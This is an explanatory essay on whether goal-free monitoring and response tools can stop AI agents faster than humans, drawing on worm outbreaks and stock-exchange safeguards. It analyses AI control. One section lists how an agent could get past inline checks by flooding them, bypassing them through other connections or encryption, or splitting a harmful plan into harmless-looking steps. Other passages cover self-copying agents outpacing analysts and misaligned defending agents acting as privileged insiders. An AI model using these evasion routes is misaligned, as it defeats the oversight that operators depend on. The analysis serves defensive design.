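# Non-agentic monitoring and response tools as defences against faster autonomous systems

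## Non-agentic tools, autonomous agents and the time available to respond

Non-agentic monitoring and response tools are programs that detect, filter, halt or forecast the behaviour of other systems and have no goals of their own. Examples include spam filters, virus scanners, firewall rules and the mechanisms that suspend trading on a stock exchange when prices fall too far. Engineers have relied on such tools for decades, mostly against human attackers and fairly simple programs.

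Autonomous agents, which choose and carry out a sequence of actions towards a goal without approval of each step, are harder to defend against. Today's AI agents are mostly language models with access to software such as a command line or a web browser. They can explore a network, try something, read the error message and try something else, and many copies can do this at once. Some researchers want to use non-agentic tools to guard against them. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose checking an agent's actions with Scientist AI, a predictor that they intend to train without giving it goals. The appeal is that a predictor without goals would have no reason to deceive its owners or collude with the agent it checks.

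The doubt is whether a tool with no goals has the speed and reach to stop a system that plans and acts faster than people do. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, made this a practical question. Much of the answer depends on where the tool is placed and what has to happen after it raises an alarm.

### What makes a system an agent

Agency comes in degrees. Bengio and colleagues rest it on three components, each of which a system can have more or less of.

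Affordances are the actions and channels of influence open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome has none, because they cannot act on the world however intelligent they are. An AI model with internet access has many. Even a model on an isolated computer has some, because its operators read its output and may act on it.

Goal-directedness is the tendency to select outputs because of the outcomes they would bring about. A chess program has it because it selects moves that lead to winning. A classifier trained only to assign accurate probabilities to labels does not, because its training rewards only a good fit to the observations. Bengio and colleagues add that a classifier does have a preference if its training artificially gives one class twice the weight of another. This matters for security, where attacks are rare and engineers often give them extra weight in training for that reason.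 Their view seems a little strict, since a classifier that leans towards the label "attack" still does not choose that label for its consequences. But engineers can easily avoid the problem by having the model report a plain probability and setting the threshold for action separately, in ordinary code. A guardrail works this way, blocking an output or action when the estimated risk exceeds a set threshold.

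The remaining component is intelligence, meaning knowledge and the ability to reason with it. The proposal depends on the fact that a detector can be highly intelligent without being an agent.

Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI system needs all three components to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one would deal with most ways of losing control of it. They still restrict two, affordances and goal-directedness, because they hold that agency is a matter of degree and that safety requires redundancy. No experiment yet supports this argument at the scale they have in mind. The argument also covers only the danger from the tool itself, and a harmless tool may still be useless as a defence.

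### Three kinds of defence

A **question-answering tool** only returns a judgement. Examples include an intrusion detector that scores a log entry and a predictor that estimates the probability that a command will destroy a database. A person or another program decides what happens next. Bengio and colleagues concede that such a tool still has some influence on the world, because its users make decisions based on its answers.

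A **fixed-response tool** connects a condition to an action that its designers chose in advance. A firewall drops traffic from a forbidden address, and a login system locks an account after ten wrong passwords. The response may be extremely fast. It may also do damage, since a rule that cuts a hospital off from its network does so whenever its condition is met, even if there is no attack. The tool does not look for another way when the first one fails. A long script with many branches is also a fixed-response tool, as long as somebody wrote every branch beforehand. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale of autonomy from level 0, a single request and a single response, to level 4, continuous planning, action and learning. It puts systems that use tools with preset logic at level 2 and the beginning of planning at level 3.

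A **defending agent** investigates and plans. Lazer and colleagues describe classical monitoring as comparing predefined streams of data with fixed thresholds and rules. Agentic monitoring keeps earlier events in memory, widens an inquiry from one alert to the connected users, machines and processes, and fetches more logs when the first finding warrants it. Some systems then start to contain the intruder. Organisations have good reason to want such agents, because static rules work poorly against attacks that keep changing, and a system that can follow a lead may find something that no rule covers.

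A defending agent is still an agent, even though it works for the defenders. It has a goal, keeping the network free of intruders, and it reasons about which steps will serve that goal. Its affordances are often wide, since containment can mean revoking passwords, changing access rights or running code on other people's machines. An organisation that buys one to protect itself from agents therefore has one more agent to worry about. Lazer and colleagues report warnings that misaligned or deceptive agents in this position could behave like insiders with high privileges, and they note that such systems lack formal safety guarantees when conditions change or an attacker manipulates them. They also summarise work by Knack and Burke, who found that defending agents can detect and contain threats rapidly but need explicit limits on irreversible actions. In practice, such limits bring back a fixed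 rule or a person to constrain the agent.

Whether a defence is agentic depends on the whole system, not just the model. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a user who repeatedly asks a predictor what an agent would do to achieve some goal. A scaffold, meaning ordinary program code that calls the model, uses its answers and decides what happens next, carries out each answer and includes the new observations in the next question. Although each call to the model is a harmless request for a prediction, the loop as a whole is an agent. Anyone who wants a non-agentic defence therefore has to read the code around the detector as well as the detector's documentation.

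### The timing condition

An after-the-fact monitor reads records of actions already taken and raises an alarm. It can prevent a harm only if

detection time + decision time + execution time < time to harm.

The left-hand side is the response time, measured from the first harmful action until the response takes effect. The right-hand side is the time from that same action until the damage the defence is meant to prevent.

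The idea is old in computer security. The security author Winn Schwartau writes it as P > D + R, meaning that protection must hold for longer than detection and reaction take together. Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security?*, trace this to his 1999 work and use it to build a mathematical game in which attacker and defender each choose when to move. Splitting reaction into decision and execution is useful here because the two can take very different amounts of time. Software can block an account in milliseconds, but the decision to block it may have to wait until someone is available.

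Schwartau gives the example of a jewellery shop robbery in which the window offers no protection. The police need 20 seconds to analyse the call, 20 seconds to find a car and between one and four minutes to drive there. The robbers expect the police response to take two minutes in total. Detection adds one second, bringing the total to 121 seconds, so even the best alarm would save at most one second.

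Farhang and Grossklags open with a real case in which a threat was easy to detect but the defender was not available to respond. On 17 February 2014, the co-pilot of an Ethiopian Airlines flight told ground control that he had hijacked the aircraft and was heading for Geneva. The plane landed at 6:02 a.m., but the Swiss Air Force did not operate before 8 a.m. on weekdays.

They also looked for actual times in a database of publicly disclosed breaches that runs to 2016. They found an exact time to discovery for 150 incidents, with an average of 198 days and a minimum of ten hours. Only five incidents had an exact time for the theft of data, ranging from two days to two months. In the four incidents with exact figures for both, the thieves had finished before anyone noticed them. Four cases prove very little, and it may be more telling that so few organisations recorded the times.

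Those attackers had days or weeks, but AI agents could act faster. Lazer and colleagues report that IBM's ATOM platform, which divides the response to security incidents among several agents, resolves many incidents within seconds. ATOM is defensive, but an attacking agent working at a similar pace would finish before an analyst could open the alert.

Suppose a monitor scans the logs once a minute, an analyst takes ten minutes to decide, and the command that locks the account takes five seconds. The response then takes about eleven minutes. If the monitor scanned every second, the response would still take over ten minutes, which is too slow to stop an intrusion that takes five. The defenders would have to shorten the decision or slow the intruder down.

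A response that misses the deadline can still prevent some of the harm. An article in Times Higher Education measures the maximum risk to a network by its exposure time, the period in which an intruder can act unhindered. This measure suits harms that accumulate. If an agent is copying files one after another, a late response still protects the files the agent has not reached. A late response does not help when the harm comes from a single irreversible step, such as publishing a secret key.

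### Checks that an action must pass

An inline check must approve each command, message or payment before it takes effect, so an agent gains no advantage at that point from being faster than the check. If each check takes a fifth of a second, an agent that could otherwise issue fifty commands a second, one after another, can issue at most five.

A slow decision reduces security when a monitor reviews actions after they happen. With an inline check, it delays work instead, because harmless actions wait along with harmful ones. Even a person can serve as an inline check, though the agent may then be idle overnight while it waits for a decision. Few customers would pay for an agent that waits this long, so designers look for automatic checks.

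An agent that cannot act before a check finishes may still get past it, most simply by overloading it. The agent, or a thousand copies of it, may submit more actions than the check can examine, so the operator has to decide beforehand whether unexamined actions go through or wait. Letting them through allows an agent to evade the check by flooding it, while making them wait means that a flood stops everyone's work.

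Bypassing the check is often easier, because it applies only to what goes through it. An agent may find a second network connection, an old account that nobody closed, or an employee willing to paste a command into another window. Encryption can have the same effect, since the check cannot evaluate messages it cannot read.

Finally, the check may misjudge an action that it does examine. An agent can divide a harmful plan into steps that each look innocent, and the plan is harder to detect if separate checks handle separate steps. Bengio and colleagues require a guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards, since otherwise the agent could circumvent it too easily. But a highly capable model generally takes longer and costs more to run than a simple rule, and an inline check adds that delay and expense to every action, including harmless ones.

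### False alarms and the person who has to answer them

Three quantities describe how well a detector performs. Coverage is the share of a system's actions, channels and machines that the defence can see or stop. The catch rate is the share of visible harmful actions that it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags. If harmful actions are spread evenly across channels, a detector that covers 60% of the channels and catches 90% of the harmful actions in them will flag 54% of all harmful actions (0.6 × 0.9). An agent that has found the other 40% of channels will favour them, so the actual share will be lower.

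The false alarm rate causes the most trouble, because even a low rate produces many false alarms when a system takes a very large number of actions. Suppose a system takes 1,000,000 actions a day, 10 of which are harmful. The detector has full coverage, a catch rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

| | Actions per day | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Harmless | 999,990 | about 1,000 | about 998,990 |

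Only 9 of the 1,009 alarms, or about 0.9%, are real, even though the detector correctly classifies 99.9% of harmless actions.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this argument for a small computer network that produces 1,000,000 records a day, of which 20 belong to intrusions. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, only about 2% of alarms are real even if the detector catches every intrusion. For two thirds of alarms to be real, the false alarm rate has to fall to about 0.001%. The catch rate has little effect on this share. At that false alarm rate, lowering the catch rate from 100% to 70% reduces the share of real alarms from 66% to 58%.

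Detectors were still far from Axelsson's target more than twenty years later. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), most machine-learning detectors that work without signatures of known attacks had false alarm rates of around 1 in 100, with rare exceptions at 1 in 1,000. A rate of 1 in 100 would produce 10,000 false alarms a day in the example above. Matching against known signatures is much more precise, but it fails entirely against new variants, according to *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026). An agent that can write its own attack code may produce many such variants.

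If an analyst takes five minutes to examine each alarm, 1,009 alarms take 84 hours. In an eight-hour day the analyst can examine 96, less than a tenth of the total, and these will include on average fewer than one of the nine real alarms. Axelsson feared that the security officer would do worse and learn to ignore the alarms altogether.

*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) reports this problem in a detector of malicious commands, which raised far more false alarms than the researchers had expected. They still recommend accepting false alarms and having analysts sift through them, because a stricter detector would miss real attacks. That advice is reasonable when an intruder stays for weeks, but it fails against an agent that finishes in minutes, because the decision time includes the five minutes for the alarm in question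 and the time for every alarm ahead of it in the queue.

Software can shorten the queue by grouping alarms. An intrusion usually leaves several traces (Axelsson assumes ten records for each), so four alarms about one account deserve attention before a single alarm about another. But waiting for the fourth alarm delays detection, and a disguise that gets the first action past the detector may well work for the other nine.

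The other option is to let the tool respond without human approval. This removes the queue, but the tool then acts on all 1,009 alarms, and whether that is tolerable depends on the response. If the tool holds a suspicious action for a few seconds while a slower, more accurate model checks it, hardly anyone will notice a thousand delays among a million actions. If it disconnects a machine each time, the organisation will soon switch the tool off. An automatic response therefore has to cause little disruption and be easy to reverse, or the detector that triggers it needs a false alarm rate far below 0.1%.

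## Internet worms, 2001 to 2004: how fast and how wide an automatic defence must be

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network without anyone's help. An infected machine sends messages to other machines, and any machine with the right software flaw becomes infected and does the same. The worm repeats a single attack that somebody wrote in advance, with no planning of its own. It spreads faster than people can respond because every newly infected machine adds to the attack. Between 2001 and 2004, researchers measured several large outbreaks and worked out how fast and how widely deployed an automatic defence would have to be.

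### Code Red and Slammer

Code Red attacked Microsoft's web server software. Microsoft had released a patch on 26 June 2001, but hundreds of thousands of machines still lacked it when the worm's main version began to spread on 19 July. Moore, Shannon and Brown, in *Code-Red*, counted more than 359,000 infected machines in under 14 hours, with a peak of about 2,000 new infections a minute. Each infected machine sent about 11 probes a second to random internet addresses. The researchers detected these machines by monitoring a large block of unused addresses, where nearly all the sudden traffic had to come from the worm. An earlier version had spread slowly because a programming mistake started its random-number generator from the same value every time, so every infected machine probed the same list of addresses.

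Slammer, also known as Sapphire, appeared on 25 January 2003 and attacked Microsoft's database software, again through a flaw that already had a patch. Moore, Paxson and colleagues estimate in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) that it infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 in total. It carried no destructive code, but its traffic overloaded networks, put cash machines out of service and led to cancelled flights.

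Slammer spread faster than Code Red because it fitted into a single packet of 404 bytes that needed no reply, while Code Red had to open a connection to each address and wait for a response. A machine infected with Slammer could therefore send copies as fast as its internet line allowed, averaging about 4,000 a second early in the outbreak.

People responded quickly by ordinary standards. Within an hour, many sites were blocking the port that Slammer used, which was safe because the port carried little legitimate traffic. But even the first filters came long after the worm had infected almost every vulnerable machine, so they relieved the congestion without limiting the spread.

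### What a minute of delay costs

Both outbreaks began roughly as the standard model of an epidemic predicts:

di/dt = βi(1 − i)

Here i is the fraction of vulnerable machines that are infected, t is time, and β is the contact rate, the average number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine reaches per unit of time. The uninfected fraction, 1 − i, is close to 1 early on, so the infection grows exponentially, doubling every (ln 2)/β. Later, most of the vulnerable machines that probes reach are already infected, so growth slows.

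For a worm that picks addresses at random, β = rN/2³², where r is the number of probes each infected machine sends per second, N is the number of vulnerable machines, and 2³² (about 4.3 billion) is the number of possible addresses. With 4,000 probes a second and 75,000 vulnerable machines, the doubling time is about ten seconds. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) puts Slammer's actual doubling time during the first minute at 8.5 seconds, give or take one second.

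At that rate, a 60-second delay multiplies the number of infected machines by 2^(60/8.5), or about 133. The same report gives Code Red a doubling time of about 37 minutes, so that delay adds only about 2%. The 37 minutes may be too long, because the curve fitted in *Code-Red* has a growth rate of 1.6 per hour, which means doubling every 26 minutes. Even at that rate, a 60-second delay would add just under 3%. An analyst who took ten minutes to decide would have let Code Red grow by a fifth to a third, and would have acted too late to contain Slammer.

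The factor of 133 applies only to the start of an outbreak. Once more than 1/133 of the vulnerable machines are infected, too few remain for another 133-fold increase. Slammer also stopped following the model after a few minutes, when its probe rate abruptly levelled off because infected machines were competing for bandwidth and some networks had failed under the load. Together, the infected machines never sent much more than 55 million probes a second, although 75,000 machines at the early average rate would have sent 300 million. Starting from one machine, the model predicts 90% infection in under three minutes, but the measurements show only that this happened within ten minutes. Defenders cannot count on a worm's own traffic to slow it down.

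### How quickly a quarantine must act

In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues studied how well automatic containment could work, whatever the technology. They simulated a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and each infected machine sending ten probes a second. After a machine was infected, a fixed reaction time passed before all the others began to block it. The reaction time covers detecting the infection, distributing the warning and activating the block, so it plays the same role as the response time in the timing condition.

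They measured the share of vulnerable machines infected after 24 hours, which they considered a reasonable minimum time for specialists to develop and distribute a cure. Because a worm that happens to find a few victims early can spread much faster than average, they ran each case at least 100 times and reported the level that 95% of runs stayed below. Without any defence, the worm infected an average of 55% of the machines in four hours, but in 5% of runs it infected at least 80%, so a defence designed for the average outbreak would fail regularly.

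The simulations compared two blocking methods. **Address blacklisting** drops all traffic from machines known to be infected. **Content filtering** drops any packet that contains the worm's signature, a string of bytes found in every copy, whichever machine sent it. The reaction times in the table are for the case where every machine on the internet takes part and receives each warning at the same moment.

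| Probes per second from each infected machine | Share of machines infected, at most | Blacklisting must react within | Content filtering must react within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (similar to Code Red) | 1% | 20 minutes | 2 hours |
| 100 | 10% | 3 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 1,000 | 10% | no figure given | 2 minutes |

The 20-minute limit follows from the model. An infected machine takes on average 2³²/(10 × 360,000) seconds, or about 20 minutes, to find a victim. If defenders block each infected machine sooner than that, it infects fewer than one other on average and the outbreak dies out; if they take longer, the outbreak keeps growing despite the blocking. When blacklisting had a reaction time of two hours, the worm infected every vulnerable machine within the day.

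Content filtering allows more time because one signature blocks every copy of the worm at once, including copies on machines nobody has identified. The worm spreads freely until the filter starts, then it stops spreading.

*Internet Quarantine* gives 10% infection for the 18-minute limit in one passage and 1% in another. The 10% figure must be correct. A worm ten times as fast as Code Red leaves a tenth of the time to react, so holding infection to 1% would require a reaction within about 12 minutes.

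The simulations did not include Slammer, which had far fewer vulnerable machines than Code Red but a far higher probe rate. By the formula for β, it was roughly equivalent to a worm with 360,000 vulnerable machines and about 830 probes a second. Content filtering would have had a little over two minutes to hold infections to 10%, and blacklisting would have had about 14 seconds to stop the worm from growing.

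### How much of the internet must take part

In practice, some networks would install a defence and others would not. To test the effect of this, Moore and colleagues reconstructed the internet's routes from a routing table of 19 July 2001, the day of the Code Red outbreak, and placed about 339,000 of the worm's victims on them. They tried content filters in two places: at the edge of customers' networks, where a filter inspects only that customer's traffic, and inside the largest internet providers, where it also inspects traffic passing between other networks.

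Filters at the largest internet providers contained Code Red much better than filters at customer networks. With a two-hour reaction time and filters at three quarters of customer networks, the worm infected over a quarter of the vulnerable machines. Filters at the 20 largest providers limited it to a minority of those machines, and filters at the 40 largest kept it below 5%. The ten largest providers covered 88% of the paths between vulnerable machines, a larger share than three quarters of the customer networks covered.

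Even this was too little against faster worms. With filters at the 100 largest providers, a worm sending 100 probes a second infected 18% of the machines even if the filters reacted in less than a second. A worm sending 60 probes a second infected 10% regardless of the reaction time. The filters could keep infections to 1% only if the worm sent no more than 30 probes a second. With filters at half the customer networks instead, that limit fell to two probes a second.

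A fast worm sends enough probes to find the few paths without a filter. *Internet Quarantine* puts these at 0.3% of all paths, but according to its table, that is the share of paths between networks. The share between individual machines is 1.1%, and a faster reaction cannot make up for a gap of either size.

Organising such a defence would also be a problem, because a hundred competing companies would have to install compatible filters, accept signatures from one another and apply them within minutes without human review. A false signature would then block legitimate traffic across most of the internet just as quickly.

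### Limiting connections without recognising the worm

*Throttling Viruses* (Williamson, 2002) proposed limiting the rate at which a machine can contact new machines. An ordinary machine mostly contacts machines it has contacted recently, while one infected with a fast worm contacts as many new ones as it can, so the limit slows the worm without disrupting most normal work. This defence does not require knowing which machines are infected, as blacklisting does, or having a signature, as content filtering does.

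*Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (Twycross and Williamson, 2003) describes a working throttle. The program keeps a list of five recent destinations and lets connections to these through immediately. When the list is full, connections to any other address join a queue, and the program releases one destination from it per second. If the queue reaches 100 entries, the program stops all new connections from that machine.

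The tool's responses are fixed, and the first is mild. It delays some connections, but a legitimate connection that it delays usually arrives only a second or so late. The tool responds drastically only when the queue of delayed connections grows long, which hardly ever happens in normal use.

On a test network, the throttle stopped Nimda, a worm from 2001, in a quarter of a second, after one connection had gone through. A version adapted to Slammer's type of traffic stopped that worm in 0.02 seconds, before any packets left the machine. A test worm making 20 connections a second took 5.44 seconds to stop, about the time it takes to fill the queue at that rate. The times for the faster worms are shorter than expected from their stated rates, possibly because the program counted repeated attempts at the same connection separately.

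The throttle stops the machine it runs on from infecting others but does not protect that machine, so its value depends on how many owners install it. Twycross and Williamson released Nimda on a network of 16 vulnerable machines, ten times for each level of deployment. Without throttles, the worm reached all 16 in just over 20 minutes, and throttles on a quarter or half of the machines did not slow it. With throttles on three quarters, it infected about half the machines in the same time and had not reached all of them after 70 minutes. With throttles on every machine, it did not spread.

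The throttle caused little disruption in early trials. Researchers who ran it on their own machines reported no problems, and it never mistook legitimate traffic for a worm when the team replayed recorded traffic from Hewlett-Packard's internal network. A mail server or a web crawler would probably need a higher limit, because it contacts new machines all day.

A worm that contacts only one new machine per second never fills the queue, so it can keep spreading indefinitely, but slowly. If every infected machine had kept to that rate, Slammer would have doubled about every 11 hours instead of every 8.5 seconds, which is slow enough that system administrators could have handled it.

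### Writing signatures automatically

Content filtering needs a signature within minutes, but specialists took hours or days to write one by hand. Singh, Estan and colleagues built EarlyBird, a program that generates signatures automatically (*Automated Worm Fingerprinting*, 2004). It relies on the observation that, in legitimate traffic, the same string of bytes rarely travels from many senders to many receivers.

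EarlyBird computes short numerical fingerprints of each packet's content and of 40-byte pieces of it, and counts how often each fingerprint occurs with the same type of service. Within 60 seconds, nearly all content appears only once or twice. If a fingerprint passes a threshold of three, the program starts counting its distinct senders and receivers. Once both counts exceed 30, it reports the content as a probable worm and writes a rule that a network filter can use to block it. To keep up with the traffic, it examines only one in 64 of the 40-byte pieces, but it always selects the same ones. All worms known at the time had at least 400 bytes of unchanging content, so the chance of the sampling missing every piece of one is below 0.4%.

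EarlyBird ran for eight months on part of the University of California, San Diego campus network, monitoring the traffic of about 5,000 machines. It detected every worm that public security mailing lists reported in that period, and it produced signatures for some new worms well before anyone published one. Singh and colleagues also checked a recording of the traffic against more than 340 published rules for worms and found no worm that EarlyBird had missed. They acknowledge that they could not measure how often it missed worms, because nobody knew exactly which worms were present on a live network.

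The main setting is how many distinct senders and receivers a string must have before EarlyBird reports it. With a threshold of two, EarlyBird found Slammer's signature within one second, but it also reported more than 1,000 other strings in ten minutes. With a threshold of 30, it took up to five seconds and reported only five or six strings, two of which belonged to real worms. A short list of known harmless strings filtered out the rest.

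Some false alarms over longer periods were harder to remove. More than 2,000 combinations of standard mail and web headers looked like worms until the researchers excluded them. Bulk email also triggered alarms, as did popular files on BitTorrent, a file-sharing system where users exchange pieces of the same file. Both involve identical content travelling between many senders and receivers, so EarlyBird could not distinguish them from a worm by its criteria. Automatic blocking would have interrupted the downloads, and mistakenly blocking common web headers could have cut off much of the web.

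EarlyBird would also need longer than one to five seconds at the start of an outbreak, because a site has to wait for enough infected machines to reach it. Slammer had long since spread across the internet when EarlyBird detected it, and in one recording its packets came from more than 3,000 senders. Each machine infected with Slammer would hit a site with 65,000 addresses about once every 16 seconds. Given the worm's early growth, 30 different machines would have hit the site about 50 seconds after the first infection. About 70 machines would be infected by then, leaving a little over a minute to send the signature to filters across the internet. That might just be enough, but the campus trial did not test distribution on anything near that scale.

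Slow worms take longer to detect. In May 2004 the Kibvu.B worm tried to infect machines on the campus only 37 times in 40 minutes, and EarlyBird needed nearly all of those attempts to reach its threshold. The delay did little harm because the worm spread so slowly.

Kim and Karp (2004) developed a similar system, Autograph, at about the same time. According to Singh and colleagues, Autograph looks for repeated content only in traffic from senders with many failed connections. It therefore cannot detect a worm like Slammer, which opens no connections.

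### What carries over to AI agents

Signatures lose most of their value against an AI agent, because it can vary its attack from one machine to the next, whereas a worm repeats the same one. *Internet Quarantine* notes that if every copy of a worm looks different, content filtering works no better than blacklisting. In the simulated Code Red outbreak, that would cut the time available to respond from two hours to 20 minutes. Against an agent that varies its attack, EarlyBird might find no repeated string.

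The rule behind blacklisting holds whatever methods the attacker uses. An outbreak shrinks if defenders cut off compromised machines before they have compromised, on average, one other machine each. Defenders still have to recognise a compromised machine, which is harder when its behaviour changes. But they may have more time against an AI agent than they had against Slammer, because the agent has to run a language model between steps. If an agent needs ten minutes to break into a machine and start a copy of itself there, the number of copies doubles every ten minutes. Each minute of delay then adds about 7% to that number, and an analyst who took an hour to work through a queue of alarms would face 64 times as many copies as at the start.

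All of this applies only to agents that spread by copying themselves. If a single agent steals one company's files, there is no exponential growth to interrupt, and the defender must meet the timing condition for that one theft.

Rate limits seem at first to work well against other attackers as well as worms, because a throttle does not depend on the method of attack. Twycross and Williamson argue that there are countless ways to write a worm but far fewer ways for it to behave if it is to spread quickly. Their argument holds for worms that search at random, which waste nearly all their probes. Only about one address in 12,000 was vulnerable to Code Red, and about one in 57,000 to Slammer.

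An attacker with a list of vulnerable machines wastes almost no contacts. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) described worms that carry such a list in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, and an agent could compile one by reading public records or slowly exploring a network. If every contact succeeded at once, the infection would double in less than a second even with each machine limited to one new contact per second. Rate limits remain useful against agents that have to try many targets, passwords or commands, but an agent that already knows its targets may need so few actions that no tolerable limit would stop it.

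The deployment results probably understate the problem, because the simulated worms found the unfiltered 1.1% of paths by chance and an agent could look for them deliberately.

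## Stock exchanges: automatic halts against faster trading programs

Stock exchanges offer a good test of whether fixed rules can restrain faster programs. Trading programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, without a person approving each order. Exchanges defend themselves with simple rules, such as suspending trading when a price falls too quickly. Unlike the defenders against worms, an exchange can always refuse a trade, because trades on it happen only when its computer matches a buyer's order with a seller's.

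### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Staff of the US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the episode in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

The crash began in the E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies and trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Worries about Greek debt had already unsettled the market, and the orders waiting to buy E-Minis had shrunk by 55% since the morning. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The program finished in 20 minutes, while the company had once taken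 more than five hours to sell that many contracts.

High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very rapidly and hold little at any time, were probably the first buyers. They soon began reselling the contracts. This raised trading volume, and the fund's program responded by selling faster. By 2:45 the high-frequency firms were mostly trading with one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold, while the price fell by another 1.7%.

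*The Flash Crash*, a study of the exchange's trading records, found that the high-frequency firms traded the same way as on the three previous days and did not cause the crash. A detector looking for unusual behaviour in each firm's program would have found little, although the price showed that something was wrong.

At 2:45:28 a CME safeguard called Stop Logic suspended trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. It is designed to interrupt chains of stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price drops to a certain level. In a rapid fall, each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. According to the regulators' *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), Stop Logic pauses trading when such a chain would carry the price outside a set range, which for the E-Mini was six points either way, or about 0.6% at the time. Traders could still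 enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange did not execute any (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price stabilised and soon began to rise.

The CFTC and SEC staff observed that selling pressure eased and interest in buying grew during the five-second pause. They concluded that a pause can give traders time to reconsider and programs time to reset. They could not prove that this pause ended the crash, because nobody knows how the price would have moved without it. A safeguard triggered by a steep fall will often operate near the lowest price, so the recovery that follows may have another cause. According to Euromoney's *CFTC and SEC come back to the flash crash*, CME itself claimed only that the pause may have moderated the slide.

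The fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, so it sold the remaining 40,000 or so in the six minutes afterwards, more than twice as fast, while the price was rising. The crash therefore ended because buyers returned, not because the large seller stopped. This is consistent with the staff's explanation, though the buyers might have returned without the pause.

The pause covered only the E-Mini, and problems in individual shares were just beginning. Many trading firms had programmed their own systems to pause when prices moved too far, and these systems now stopped trading. Each firm had good reason to check its data before continuing, but so many stopped at once that some shares had almost no buyers left. Sell orders were then filled at stub quotes, placeholder prices that market makers post without expecting them to be used. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000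 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their earlier values, some at a penny and others at $100,000. The exchanges cancelled these trades after the market closed.

In June 2010 the SEC approved a rule requiring exchanges to stop trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved by 10% in the previous five, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported. The rule still allowed the bad trades that triggered a halt.

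### Knight Capital and limits on orders

A market-wide or single-share halt does little to protect a firm from its own faulty program, because the firm can lose large sums before any halt applies. Knight Capital, a broker involved in about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million this way on 1 August 2012. In its settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the SEC traced the loss to a mistake in installing new software.

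Knight's order router divided each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. A technician copied the new software to seven of the router's eight servers. The eighth still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the setting that had once switched this code on. The old code was supposed to stop once it had traded enough shares, but it kept sending orders because in 2005 Knight had moved the function that counted the shares and had not retested the code. In 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, leaving Knight with unwanted holdings of about $3.5 billion in some shares and short positions of about $3.15 billion in others.

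From about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent a group of staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the old code. Nobody acted on them because Knight had not designed them as alerts and employees did not usually read them. Alerts at OpenAI later went unheeded too.

Knight's main risk monitor displayed the firm's positions only after trades were executed. Senior employees saw a large position building up as soon as the market opened, but deciding what to do took most of the 45 minutes. The monitor raised no automatic alarms, did not show the limits that applied and fell behind when trading was heavy. Technicians searched for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. At one point they removed the new software from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which activated the old code there as well. Knight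 had no procedure for when to disconnect the system.

The SEC had adopted the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) in November 2010 to prevent such accidents. It requires brokers to have controls that block orders before they reach the market if they would take the broker or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also block orders that appear erroneous because of their price, size or duplication of earlier orders.

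These pre-trade limits are inline checks. Before an order leaves, the check adds it to the firm's existing position and outstanding orders, and rejects it if the total is too high. The check works without identifying the fault. The SEC suggested comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it, which would have shown that the eighth server was still trading for customers whose orders were already complete.

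Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions collected, but exceeding it did not block any orders. The positions grew to about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of almost $2.5 million a second. At that rate, an enforced limit would have taken effect in about a second. An account that also held legitimate positions might have needed a higher limit, but even one of $100 million would have stopped the router in under a minute.

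Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies of one trading group. It also had an inline check on order prices, but the check did not apply to the 212 orders in question because customers had submitted them before the market opened. In October 2011 Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a different system traded on test data, and it had corrected only that system. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in the agency's first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013).

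### How price bands work

Exchanges now apply an inline check to share prices too, called limit up-limit down (LULD). It prevents trades outside a band around each share's recent price, so it can block an absurd trade that the 2010 halts would have reacted to only afterwards. The SEC approved it as a trial in May 2012 and made it permanent in April 2019.

The exchanges' committee that runs the mechanism describes its current form in the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026). The band is

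price band = reference price ± (reference price × percentage)

where the reference price is normally the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. It changes only when the new average differs by at least 1%. For shares above $3, the percentage is 5% for larger companies and certain funds, and 10% for most other securities. A large company's share with a reference price of $25.00 can therefore trade between $23.75 and $26.25.

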